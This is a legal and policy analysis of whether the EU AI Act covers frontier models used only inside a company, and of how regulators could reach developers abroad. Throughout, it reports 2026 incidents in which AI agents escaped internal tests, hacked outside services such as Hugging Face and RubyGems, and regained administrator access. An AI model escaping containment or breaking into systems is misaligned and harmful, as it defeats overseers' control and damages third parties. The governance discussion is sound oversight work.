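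The Act also covers deployers located in the Union, and anyone who uses a system under their own authority can be one. If an engineer in a company's Dublin office uses a coding agent that the company built in California, the company's European operation could fall under the Act as a deployer, regardless of where the agent was built. But the duties on large-scale risk apply to the provider of a model.

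The remaining argument relies on Article 2(1)(c), which requires only that a system's output be used in the Union. Pistillo imagines a foreign company that automates AI research at home with an internal system, then shares the results with its European staff, who use them in their work. This is the only one of his arguments that could cover a system whose users are all outside the Union.

All of this concerns AI systems, and Pistillo relies on the integration rule in Recital 97 to cover the models inside them. Staff seldom use a model on its own. To write code or run experiments, a model needs an interface, access to files and permission to run programs, which make it part of a system. The European Commission similarly explains on its help desk for the Act that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. If a developer puts such an agent into service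 for its own staff, the model inside counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

The argument is strongest when staff in the Union use the agent. The integration rule requires the company to have placed the system on the market or put it into service, and the Act ties both to the Union. If only the output reaches Europe, Article 2(1)(c) may cover the system without covering the model. That makes the output-based argument the least useful for imposing duties about loss of control, even though it reaches furthest abroad.

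Pistillo also argues that a narrow reading would have odd results. The Act could apply to a company's weaker internal tools, because they are AI systems without a general-purpose model in them, but not to its most capable ones. This is a sensible reason to prefer the broad reading where the text allows it, but it doesn't prove that the legislators intended that reading. Pistillo acknowledges that they may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models than for systems.

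In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a September article in the legal publication Lawfare, Eliška Andrš (2026) also argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act's scope just because it stays in-house. She wrote the article after OpenAI disclosed that a model it never meant to release had played the largest confirmed part in the July break-in. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that build their own successors, since much of that work would be internal.

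Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. Pistillo, who works at Apollo, doesn't present coverage as settled law either.

### The case against coverage

The simplest objection is that the Act covers AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. If the legislators had wanted a company's own use of a model to count, they could have repeated the words "putting into service" for models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI expressly refers to risks from internal use, so a legislature can cover such use in a few words.

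Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, makes a similar case from the definitions. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market, which means making it available for distribution or use in the Union. Before that, a model under research doesn't meet the definition of a general-purpose model. On this reading, none of the duties, from technical documentation to incident reports, apply until the model is placed on the market. The commentary accepts some room for interpretation, but argues that the legislators had a finished, static model in mind.

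Küsters applied this reasoning to the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Article 2(8) exempted the activity. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concluded that OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting the break-in to the AI Office. He considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they sell it.

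This argument is persuasive about testing but less so about internal deployment, which Küsters does not discuss separately. If Pistillo is right, the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once staff start to use a model for their work. A small number of OpenAI employees used its research model, so it was not only being tested. Whether the exemption still applied could then depend on whether any of them worked in the Union.

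The limiting rule in Recital 97 is a more serious problem for Pistillo, who quotes it in a footnote but does not work it into his argument. He also cites the Commission's guidelines, which list use in "internal processes" as a way of placing a model on the market, but he omits the condition that the processes be essential to a product or affect people's rights. That condition would be almost pointless if every internal use already counted. The recital's words "in any case" also suggest that the limit applies even after a company has built its model into a system.

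The integration rule and the limit are both in Recital 97 and have the same legal weight. If supporters of coverage reject the limit because a recital cannot narrow an article, they cannot rely on the rule either. They would then have to show that letting staff use a model places it on the market, which is the most strained of Pistillo's arguments. They do better to accept the whole recital, including the limit. On that basis, the Act covers an internal model if the company uses it in the Union or needs it to supply the Union market, and if that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. This reading is narrower than Pistillo's conclusion but considerably broader than Huxiu's.

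### What the Commission has said

The Commission gave its most direct answer in September 2026. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that the Commission said internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it planned to assess incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the testing exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers models that break out of a test.

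Lagodinsky has a point. A developer needs to know whether the Act applies before it starts using a model, because that is when a risk assessment would be useful. A decision made after an incident comes too late to influence the choices that led to it, even if the company can still be punished.

Later that month the Commission told Soares that the duties on large-scale risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run to its retirement. This statement is only about when the duties begin for a model the Act covers, which Pistillo treats as a separate question from whether the Act covers the model. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe may have duties while still training it, but a developer that never places the model on the market can argue that the duties never arise.

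The Commission's handling of another incident suggests that it does expect reports about some models in testing. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Euractiv describes the report as required by EU rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A duty to report would make sense only if the Act applied to at least one of the models involved.

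#### The Commission's theory about escaped models

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In a speech five days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said that its first requests to leading developers covered, among other topics, whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

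Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a new account of when the Act applies, given to Euronews by an unnamed Commission official. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and then affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident had affected customers in the EU.

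It is hard to find a basis in Article 2 for this comparison, though it is intuitive. Unlike South Korea's law, the EU Act has no general test of effects on the market. Coverage depends on whether a company has supplied or used something in the Union, or whether somebody there uses a system's output. A company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anybody. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to describe an escaped agent as put into service. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares about a related problem in EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will.

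Supporters of the Commission's view can point out that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. But an accidental escape isn't obviously a real-world test, since nobody planned it. Even if the exemption no longer applied, the Commission would still have to show that the model met one of the conditions in Article 2(1) that bring a company under the Act.

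The official's account also has the awkward consequence that the developer of an internal model would have no enforceable duty under the Act to stop the model getting out, because the Act would become enforceable only after the model got out and affected the market.

#### The possible investigations

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of the two companies in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. To win on that ground, the Commission would have to show that the companies already had a duty to assess the risk before their agents escaped. On 6 December, the investigations had not begun, and a spokesperson said that the Commission had only asked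 for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may be able to act without settling the status of internal-only models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. The testing exemption applies only to work done before a model goes on the market or into service, so OpenAI could not rely on it for Sol if it was already selling Sol in the Union when it ran the test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The next group of agents to escape might involve only models that have never been sold.

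### Four models compared

Suppose an American developer has four general-purpose models and offers none of them to customers. The table compares how the Act would apply to each model under Küsters and Huxiu's narrow reading and Pistillo's broad one.

| Model | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Commission's guidelines and statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only by US staff on US computers, for work that stays there | Not covered | Not covered, since nothing links it to the Union | Not covered |
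| Also used by staff in Dublin | Model not covered, though the system around it may be | Covered, unless it is only for scientific research | Covered if the work is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights in the Union |
| Used in the US to build a successor that the company sells in the EU | Only the successor is covered | Unclear, as it depends on whether anybody uses the model's output in the Union | Probably covered if the model was essential to providing the successor |
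| Escaped from testing and active on a European server | Not covered | Unclear, since nobody supplied or deployed it there | Covered once it affects the EU market, according to the unnamed official |

The model used in Dublin is the easiest to bring under the Act. It probably doesn't matter that the computers are in the United States, because the Commission accepts access through an API or a cloud service as a way of placing a model on the market. The type of work could matter a good deal. Under the guidelines, a model that summarises meetings for the Dublin office would probably fall outside the Act. A model that ranks job applicants there could be covered because it could affect their rights, and so could one that engineers rely on to keep a European product running, because it could well count as essential to that product.

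When a company uses an internal model to build its successor, whether the Act applies depends on how much help counts as essential. A regulator could cite the large share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes as evidence of dependence. A company could cite Anthropic's modest estimate of how much AI speeds up its research to argue that it would have built the same product without the model, only more slowly. The scientific exemption would probably not help the company, because building a model for sale is product-oriented research.

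Pistillo's argument about output is less certain when the internal system's results go into a new model in the United States, which Europeans then use. In his example, European employees use the research results themselves. A court would have to decide whether people who use the new model are also using the output of the older model that built it. Even if they are, the argument would cover the older model's system more easily than the older model itself.

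The case of an escaped model is no longer hypothetical. MLex reported in September that a new incident had come to light a week earlier, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website. Whether the Act covers an escaped model could depend on what the developer was doing with it before it escaped. If staff in Dublin were already using it for work that brings it under the Act, the Act would already have applied, and the Commission would not need its comparison with a virus. If the model had never left an American test environment, the Commission would have to rely on the harm itself.

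The model used only by American staff on American computers has no such history. Pistillo takes a broad view of what counts as use, but each of his arguments still depends on a link to the Union, whether through employees, a market or use of the output there. The possibility of future harm to Europeans is not such a link.

A developer with European customers may find it hard to keep a useful research model separate from everything it sells them. It can restrict access by office fairly easily, but the model's discoveries and code will tend to end up in its products. Separation is much easier if the company isn't ready to sell the results. It could use each internal model to build a better one, all in the United States. None of these models would clearly come under the Act until the company used one for its European business, sold a product that depended on one, or lost control of one.

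## What a foreign regulator can learn and compel before release

If a developer plans to sell a general-purpose model in the European Union, some of its duties under the EU AI Act begin around the start of training. The European Commission can therefore learn that a powerful model is coming months before anyone in Europe can use it, but it learns little about what the model can do until shortly before the sale. These duties also apply only if the Act covers the model, which is doubtful if the developer never sells it.

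### Duties that begin before a sale

*Article 52* of the Act currently requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most capable models), or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies allocate computing power well in advance. A developer should therefore estimate the total before it starts the main training run, and if that estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks can begin then.

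The notice is brief. It should give the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer arrived at it. Under the guidelines, the developer does not have to state what the model is for or whether staff will use it before customers do.

A developer has to reveal more if it argues that its model is not dangerous enough for the extra duties than if it accepts the classification. It should then supply actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. Objecting doesn't suspend the duties, and a developer cannot escape them by pointing to its safeguards. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it and classify the model on its own initiative, but only once it knows that the model exists.

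Article 55 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website) sets out the main duties for these models. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. Including development brings in risks that arise before any sale. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The duties to assess risk and to protect the model apply from the start of the main training run.

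*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into specific measures. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

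Under Measure 1.2, a developer assesses systemic risks continuously. It runs short tests at "trigger points" it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users, and does a full assessment at least once before selling the model. Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, allows a developer to continue developing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. In principle, a European rule can therefore require an American company to stop training a model, but under Measure 4.1 the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them.

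The AI Office could also learn about internal work from the Model Report, a detailed safety document about one model. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the developer has used and expects to use the model, including to build, oversee or test other models. Measure 7.3 requires a general description of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. So a developer that plans to improve a commercial model with an unreleased one should disclose this, at least in outline. But an internal model that only helps to build other internal models need not appear in any report.

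The Code also requires a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk across all its models. In it, the company has to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The wording refers to having such a model, not selling one, so this estimate could be the AI Office's earliest warning about a dangerous internal model. The estimate may be vague, though, because the company defines the tiers and can give a range of dates or probabilities.

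### One model from training to sale

Suppose an American developer has signed the Code and plans to start selling a model in the EU on 1 October 2027. The model will be its first above the threshold. On 1 March the developer estimates that training will take 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Date (2027) | What the developer does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Estimates the computing power it will need | Nothing yet |
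| By 15 March | Notifies the Commission | The estimate and the method behind it |
| By 12 April | Confirms its Framework | The unredacted Framework, within five business days |
| April to September | Trains and tests the model, and lets staff start using it | Nothing on a fixed schedule, only changes to the Framework, reports of any serious incidents and answers to any questions |
| Before 1 October | Completes the full risk assessment | The Model Report |
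| After 1 October | Sells the model and monitors its use | Updated reports if the model or its risks change materially |

The AI Office learns least from April to September, which is when the model would become dangerous if it ever does. The developer should be running tests throughout, but it doesn't have to send the results as they come in. The AI Office would see them in the Model Report, which signatories provide before placing a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

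If the developer cancels the sale in August and keeps the model for its own research, the AI Office will still have the estimate and the Framework. It won't receive the Model Report, which would include test results, an account of how staff use the model and a six-month plan. The developer also won't have to publish a summary of the training data, because that duty applies only to models on the market. The yearly review of the Framework is also counted from the date of a sale.

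The AI Office would at least know that the model existed, and it would have good reason to ask questions if no sale followed the developer's notice. If the developer had planned from the beginning to keep the model in-house, the Office might not know the model existed, because the developer could argue that the Act never applied.

A developer that has not decided whether to sell a model could exploit this by treating the model as internal for as long as possible. If it later chose to sell, it would have to notify the Commission and confirm its Framework at least two weeks before the sale. The AI Office would get the same documents, but most would arrive after training had ended.

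### Where the rules lose track of internal models

Kwon and Casper compare the EU rules with laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Congress. They find three recurring gaps in how these measures treat internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and information that only the company holds.

#### Unclear scope

The Act's definitions cause much of the uncertainty about scope, but the Code adds to it. Developers set their own risk tiers, and Kwon and Casper warn that a company could therefore describe its internal environment as lower-risk and use weaker safeguards there. That description is hard to accept after the incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped from internal environments.

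The Commission's guidelines may narrow this gap, a possibility Kwon and Casper do not discuss. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does with a model after the main training run is part of that model's life, whether before or after the sale. If an internal version and a commercial version come from the same run, the Commission could argue that they are one model and that selling one version brings both under the Act. This argument might apply to the internal relative of Astra that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July, since OpenAI later released Astra.

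The argument has weaknesses. The guidelines mainly describe successive stages of one model, but a company could say it had developed two models side by side. A company could also avoid the problem by giving its internal model a separate main training run, although that would be expensive.

#### Assessments that fall behind

Unlike a product, an internal model has no customers who want it to behave the same way from one week to the next, so its developer can retrain it every night on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. These changes can soon make a safety assessment out of date.

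The EU rules deal with changes to a model better than a law with a single test before release would. The Code links new tests to changes in the model and requires an updated Model Report after a material change, such as access to additional tools. But the developer decides what is material, and Kwon and Casper point out that many small changes could add up to a large one without any of them triggering a new assessment. If the model has never been on the market, there may be no Model Report to update.

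Tracking a model's size or computing power cannot replace new tests. It would have missed most of the differences between OpenAI's main research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, because they came from the research model's later training.

#### Information that only the company holds

Regulators hear almost nothing about an internal model from anyone outside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit drug trial plans before the trials begin. For internal AI systems, the AI Office would mostly see a company's general policy and reports of serious incidents. It might not get the incident reports if the company believes the Act doesn't cover the model.

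Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator can demand information only if the law applies, but it may need that information to show that the law applies. This is less of an obstacle in the EU when the company already sells another model there. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It could use this power to ask OpenAI, as the provider of Sol, what internal models the company has and whether anyone in Europe uses them. OpenAI might reply that the Act doesn't cover those models, but it would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. A developer with no product in Europe could ignore the request.

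Employees are another possible source. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, so it no longer depends entirely on what companies choose to report. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, although EU law can do little to protect that engineer from an American employer.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* explains that the AI Office could supervise compliance only from 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI as one of its members, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

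The Commission now has three main powers. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if those documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission request changes. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information is enough by itself to justify a fine.

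The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to ask for the source code, the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. With employee-level access, the AI Office might be able to test the less restricted versions that staff use. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

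This power still applies to a particular model. The Commission has to give its legal basis and reasons, specify the access it wants and set a deadline. It could not use one request to keep inspectors inside a company permanently to examine whatever they come across.

### Whether the Commission can take a model off the market

Under *Article 93*, the Commission "may request", where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is milder than Stan's headline, which says the EU can "block market access". The provider has to carry out the request. The Commission cannot remove the model itself, but Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes these requests as a way to enforce providers' duties.

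The July regulation also lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings in urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. These measures include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

The Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market in an emergency. In other cases it can request withdrawal and fine a company that refuses. A company could challenge the emergency power. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The company could argue that a sales ban goes beyond such rules and is a new power that only the Act itself could create.

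None of this does much about a model that its developer uses in-house. A sales ban would leave the model running on the same computers, with the same staff and the same access to the company's research. A request to reduce risk would be more useful, because the Commission could ask for better containment or monitoring. But the AI Office must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which would require access and time.

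### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes a sharp change from the previous year's cooperative approach. The AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether they pass the thresholds, prepared their documents, appointed a European representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests to leading developers also covered containment, as Virkkunen said in her October speech.

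The Commission is trying to use its powers early because containment matters most before release. But an official told Euronews that the Commission would enforce the Act during testing only after a model escapes. If it keeps to that position, it will be able to ask a developer about containment but will do little about a poor answer before an escape.

The first real test is the pair of inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not become formal proceedings by early December. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The duties already applied in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI may object that nobody had the power to fine it then.

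Staff may be a tighter constraint. The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers began. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The 38 extra posts at the AI Office should help, but the work is slow. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the outside investigators could study only part of one incident.

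The AI Office can't count on cooperation. In the months before August, it and its outside evaluators had difficulty getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission could only ask for access then, but it can now fine a provider for withholding access to a model that the Act covers. This should help with models on the European market, but it may not help with a model that a company has released only to selected customers elsewhere.

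### If a company refuses access to computers abroad

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act give officials no right to enter a building, in Europe or anywhere else. Even the broadest access request depends on the company to open a connection or hand over files. If a developer in California refuses, the Commission can only penalize the refusal as a breach.

The Commission would first issue a decision specifying the access it required and a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, the Commission could open proceedings and send its preliminary findings, and the company would have at least 21 days to reply. The Commission could then impose a fine, which the company could challenge at the EU's Court of Justice, and collect it from the company's revenue and property in Europe. In an urgent case, it could also order the company to keep the model off the European market in the meantime. Even after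 imposing a large fine, the Commission might know nothing more about the model.

A company with nothing to hide might still refuse access. It could reasonably worry that giving outsiders access to a model's weights creates another way for somebody to steal them. To address this risk, the regulation requires independent experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. A company could also say that the model is used only in the United States, so the Commission has no right to see it. The Commission would then have to win the argument about the Act's scope before it could collect a fine, without the evidence that access might have given it.

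Hungary has proposed a more direct approach, putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. A team on site, like the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants, could learn about an internal model without waiting for a notice, a sale or an accident. It could also check whether staff followed the company's safety policy day to day. But the current rules provide for access to evaluate a particular model, so a permanent presence would probably need new law. It would also need the company's consent and, in practice, the American government's, because the most important laboratories are in the United States.

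Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient, because developers still make many of the judgements that determine whether a model counts as safe. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report lower capabilities. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish its own list of where developers make such choices and to require them to explain each one. Inspectors would then know which decisions to ask about and could compare companies' answers.

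## Extending duties from the product to the company

Market-access rules are weak on unreleased models partly because of how they are written. The EU AI Act attaches its duties to models that reach the market, but lawmakers could attach them to the company instead. A developer that sold any AI product in Europe would then have safety duties for all its models, including those it never sells. However, this change would not give European officials access to a data centre in California, and a developer with nothing to sell in Europe would still have little reason to cooperate with them.

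Calls to change the rules have grown since the summer's incidents. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not with public release, so developers may have to reduce it before a launch. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, mentions scientific advisers who want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use within Europe. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, which is mainly about malicious use, recommends using the Act's periodic revisions to close gaps in its coverage.

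These calls don't settle which words should change. The table compares three possible amendments.

| Amendment | Model that staff use in Dublin | Model used only in the US by a company that sells AI in the EU | Model of a company with no EU business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a company's own use of a model in the Union a trigger | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Narrow the exemption for testing | Covered only if something else brings it under the Act | Not covered, since nothing else links it to the Union | Not covered |
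| Attach duties to every frontier developer that sells AI in the Union | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

### How a company-based rule would work

Only the last amendment covers a model that never leaves the United States. To write it, lawmakers would have to specify five things:

1. **A link to the territory.** The company, or another firm in the same group, sells an AI product or service there.
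2. **A size test.** The group spends enough on AI research worldwide to count as a frontier developer.
3. **The models covered.** The duties apply to every model the group trains, stores or uses, wherever it does so.
4. **A timetable.** The company reports at fixed intervals and before major decisions, because there may be no sale to prompt a report.
5. **A penalty.** The regulator can fine the group or, in the end, suspend its products.

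Suppose a large developer sells a translation app in Germany and uses a far more capable model in California to design its next models. Today, the AI Office might never hear of the Californian model. Under a company-based rule, selling the app would give the EU jurisdiction over the developer, which would have to report how it contains the internal model and what staff allow the model to do. If the developer refused, the EU could fine it or suspend the app.

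Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a detailed case for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

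Advocates of regulating the company argue that the features of a single model are a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less computing power than the threshold in a bill California had just considered. A law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

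Many of the risks in the paper also arise inside the company, where a review of its products would not detect them. Staff might fail to protect a valuable algorithm or to notice a saboteur among new employees. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent and the other is weaker but contains the knowledge needed to make biological weapons.

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast how American law regulates drugs and banks. The law regulates drugs one product at a time, and a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, and this seems right for internal models, given how often developers can change them. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer reports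 at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using, so nobody has to decide when a retrained model counts as new.

The proposal was written for American law, which can bind these companies because they are based in the United States. Most of the spending happens outside the European Union and South Korea, so a size test alone gives regulators there no authority over the company, and they must rely on its sales in their markets. The size test is still useful because without it, every foreign start-up with a European customer would have to report its experiments.

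A developer could try to avoid these duties by splitting its research among several companies that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. But it would be harder to prove from Brussels, where officials can't easily get a foreign group's contracts and accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that a spending threshold would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to much cheaper models.

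They leave open what the duties should be, which could range from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which also favours regulating companies, suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. A foreign regulator could demand disclosure on its own authority, but it would need permission to place staff in a developer's offices.

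### Rules that already reach production abroad

A company-based AI rule would have some precedent, since governments already use market access to influence how foreign companies behave in their own countries.

#### Foreign drug plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make drugs for American patients. It can't force entry, but American law treats a drug as adulterated if the plant delays, limits or refuses an inspection. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, explains this rule in a report on a Chinese laboratory that refused an inspection in 2018. The laboratory tested ingredients for other companies' drugs, so the rule also applies to contractors. *Six Asian Firms Blocked for Refusing FDA Inspections* (Brennan, 2018) reports that four Chinese firms, one Indian firm and one South Korean firm lost the right to ship to the United States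 in a single month.

FDA's *Import Alert 66-40* provides for holding drugs at the border, without examining them, when a plant's methods appear to fall below manufacturing standards. For imported food, under FDA guidance, a refusal to allow inspection can count whether it comes from the plant or from the foreign government. An AI law could copy this rule, so that a developer couldn't use its government's ban on access as an excuse, but the developer would then lose sales because of a decision its government had made.

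Inspections abroad take a lot of staff. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the FDA still had persistent vacancies among its specialists in foreign drug inspections as of November 2021. The FDA has since decided to make more surprise visits, according to *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*.

The comparison with AI fails because suspending a developer's chatbot would not make its internal model any safer. The FDA inspects a plant to check the drug that Americans will take, so if the plant refuses inspection, the agency protects patients by keeping the drug out. Suspending a chatbot would only put pressure on the developer, which would work only if the developer wanted the sales badly enough.

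#### Corporate due diligence

The EU's due diligence law, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), is a closer match because it doesn't depend on a dangerous product reaching Europe. It requires large companies to deal with harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains. As amended in February 2026, it covers a foreign company if the company or its group has a turnover of more than €1.5 billion in the EU in two consecutive financial years. If the company has no branch in the EU, the member state where it earns the most supervises it. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, puts the maximum penalty at 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

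The EU has already adopted a law that imposes duties on companies selling in Europe for what they do elsewhere. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of 2,907 companies above the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU.

As it stands, the directive would do little about loss of control. A lawyer could argue that a developer with poor containment endangers people's right to life, but the directive neither requires developers to test their models nor gives regulators the power to examine them. A frontier developer could also earn too little in Europe to reach the directive's revenue threshold.

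The EU evidently has the legal means to write a law like the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, but its governments and parliament may not want to keep a strict one, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to extend the same method to AI. The 2025 deal on amendments to the directive cut the number of companies covered by about 70 percent. According to the European Commission, most of the national rules will start to apply in July 2029, and nobody has yet enforced them against a foreign company.

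#### Shrimp and turtles

Another country might challenge a company-based AI rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to limit barriers to each other's exports. The best-known WTO case on foreign production methods concerned shrimp imports.

Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. The United States required its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, and banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

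In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an exception for conservation could cover the American law. The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. The Appellate Body later recalled in *United States* (2001) that exporting countries had faced a "single, rigid and unbending requirement" to adopt essentially the American programme. American officials turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if it had been caught with approved devices. They gave rejected countries no hearing and no written reasons, and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. According to the WTO's summary, countries mainly in the Caribbean received technical and financial help and more time to adapt, but the four Asian countries did not.

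The United States kept the law and the ban but rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a different programme if it was "comparable in effectiveness". Officials had to consider local fishing conditions and explain any preliminary refusal. The United States also joined, and helped pay for, talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

Malaysia challenged the new version, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate one, and that a country should not make access to its market depend on standards it had set alone. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2001 and ruled that the ban could stay as long as the United States kept making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement.

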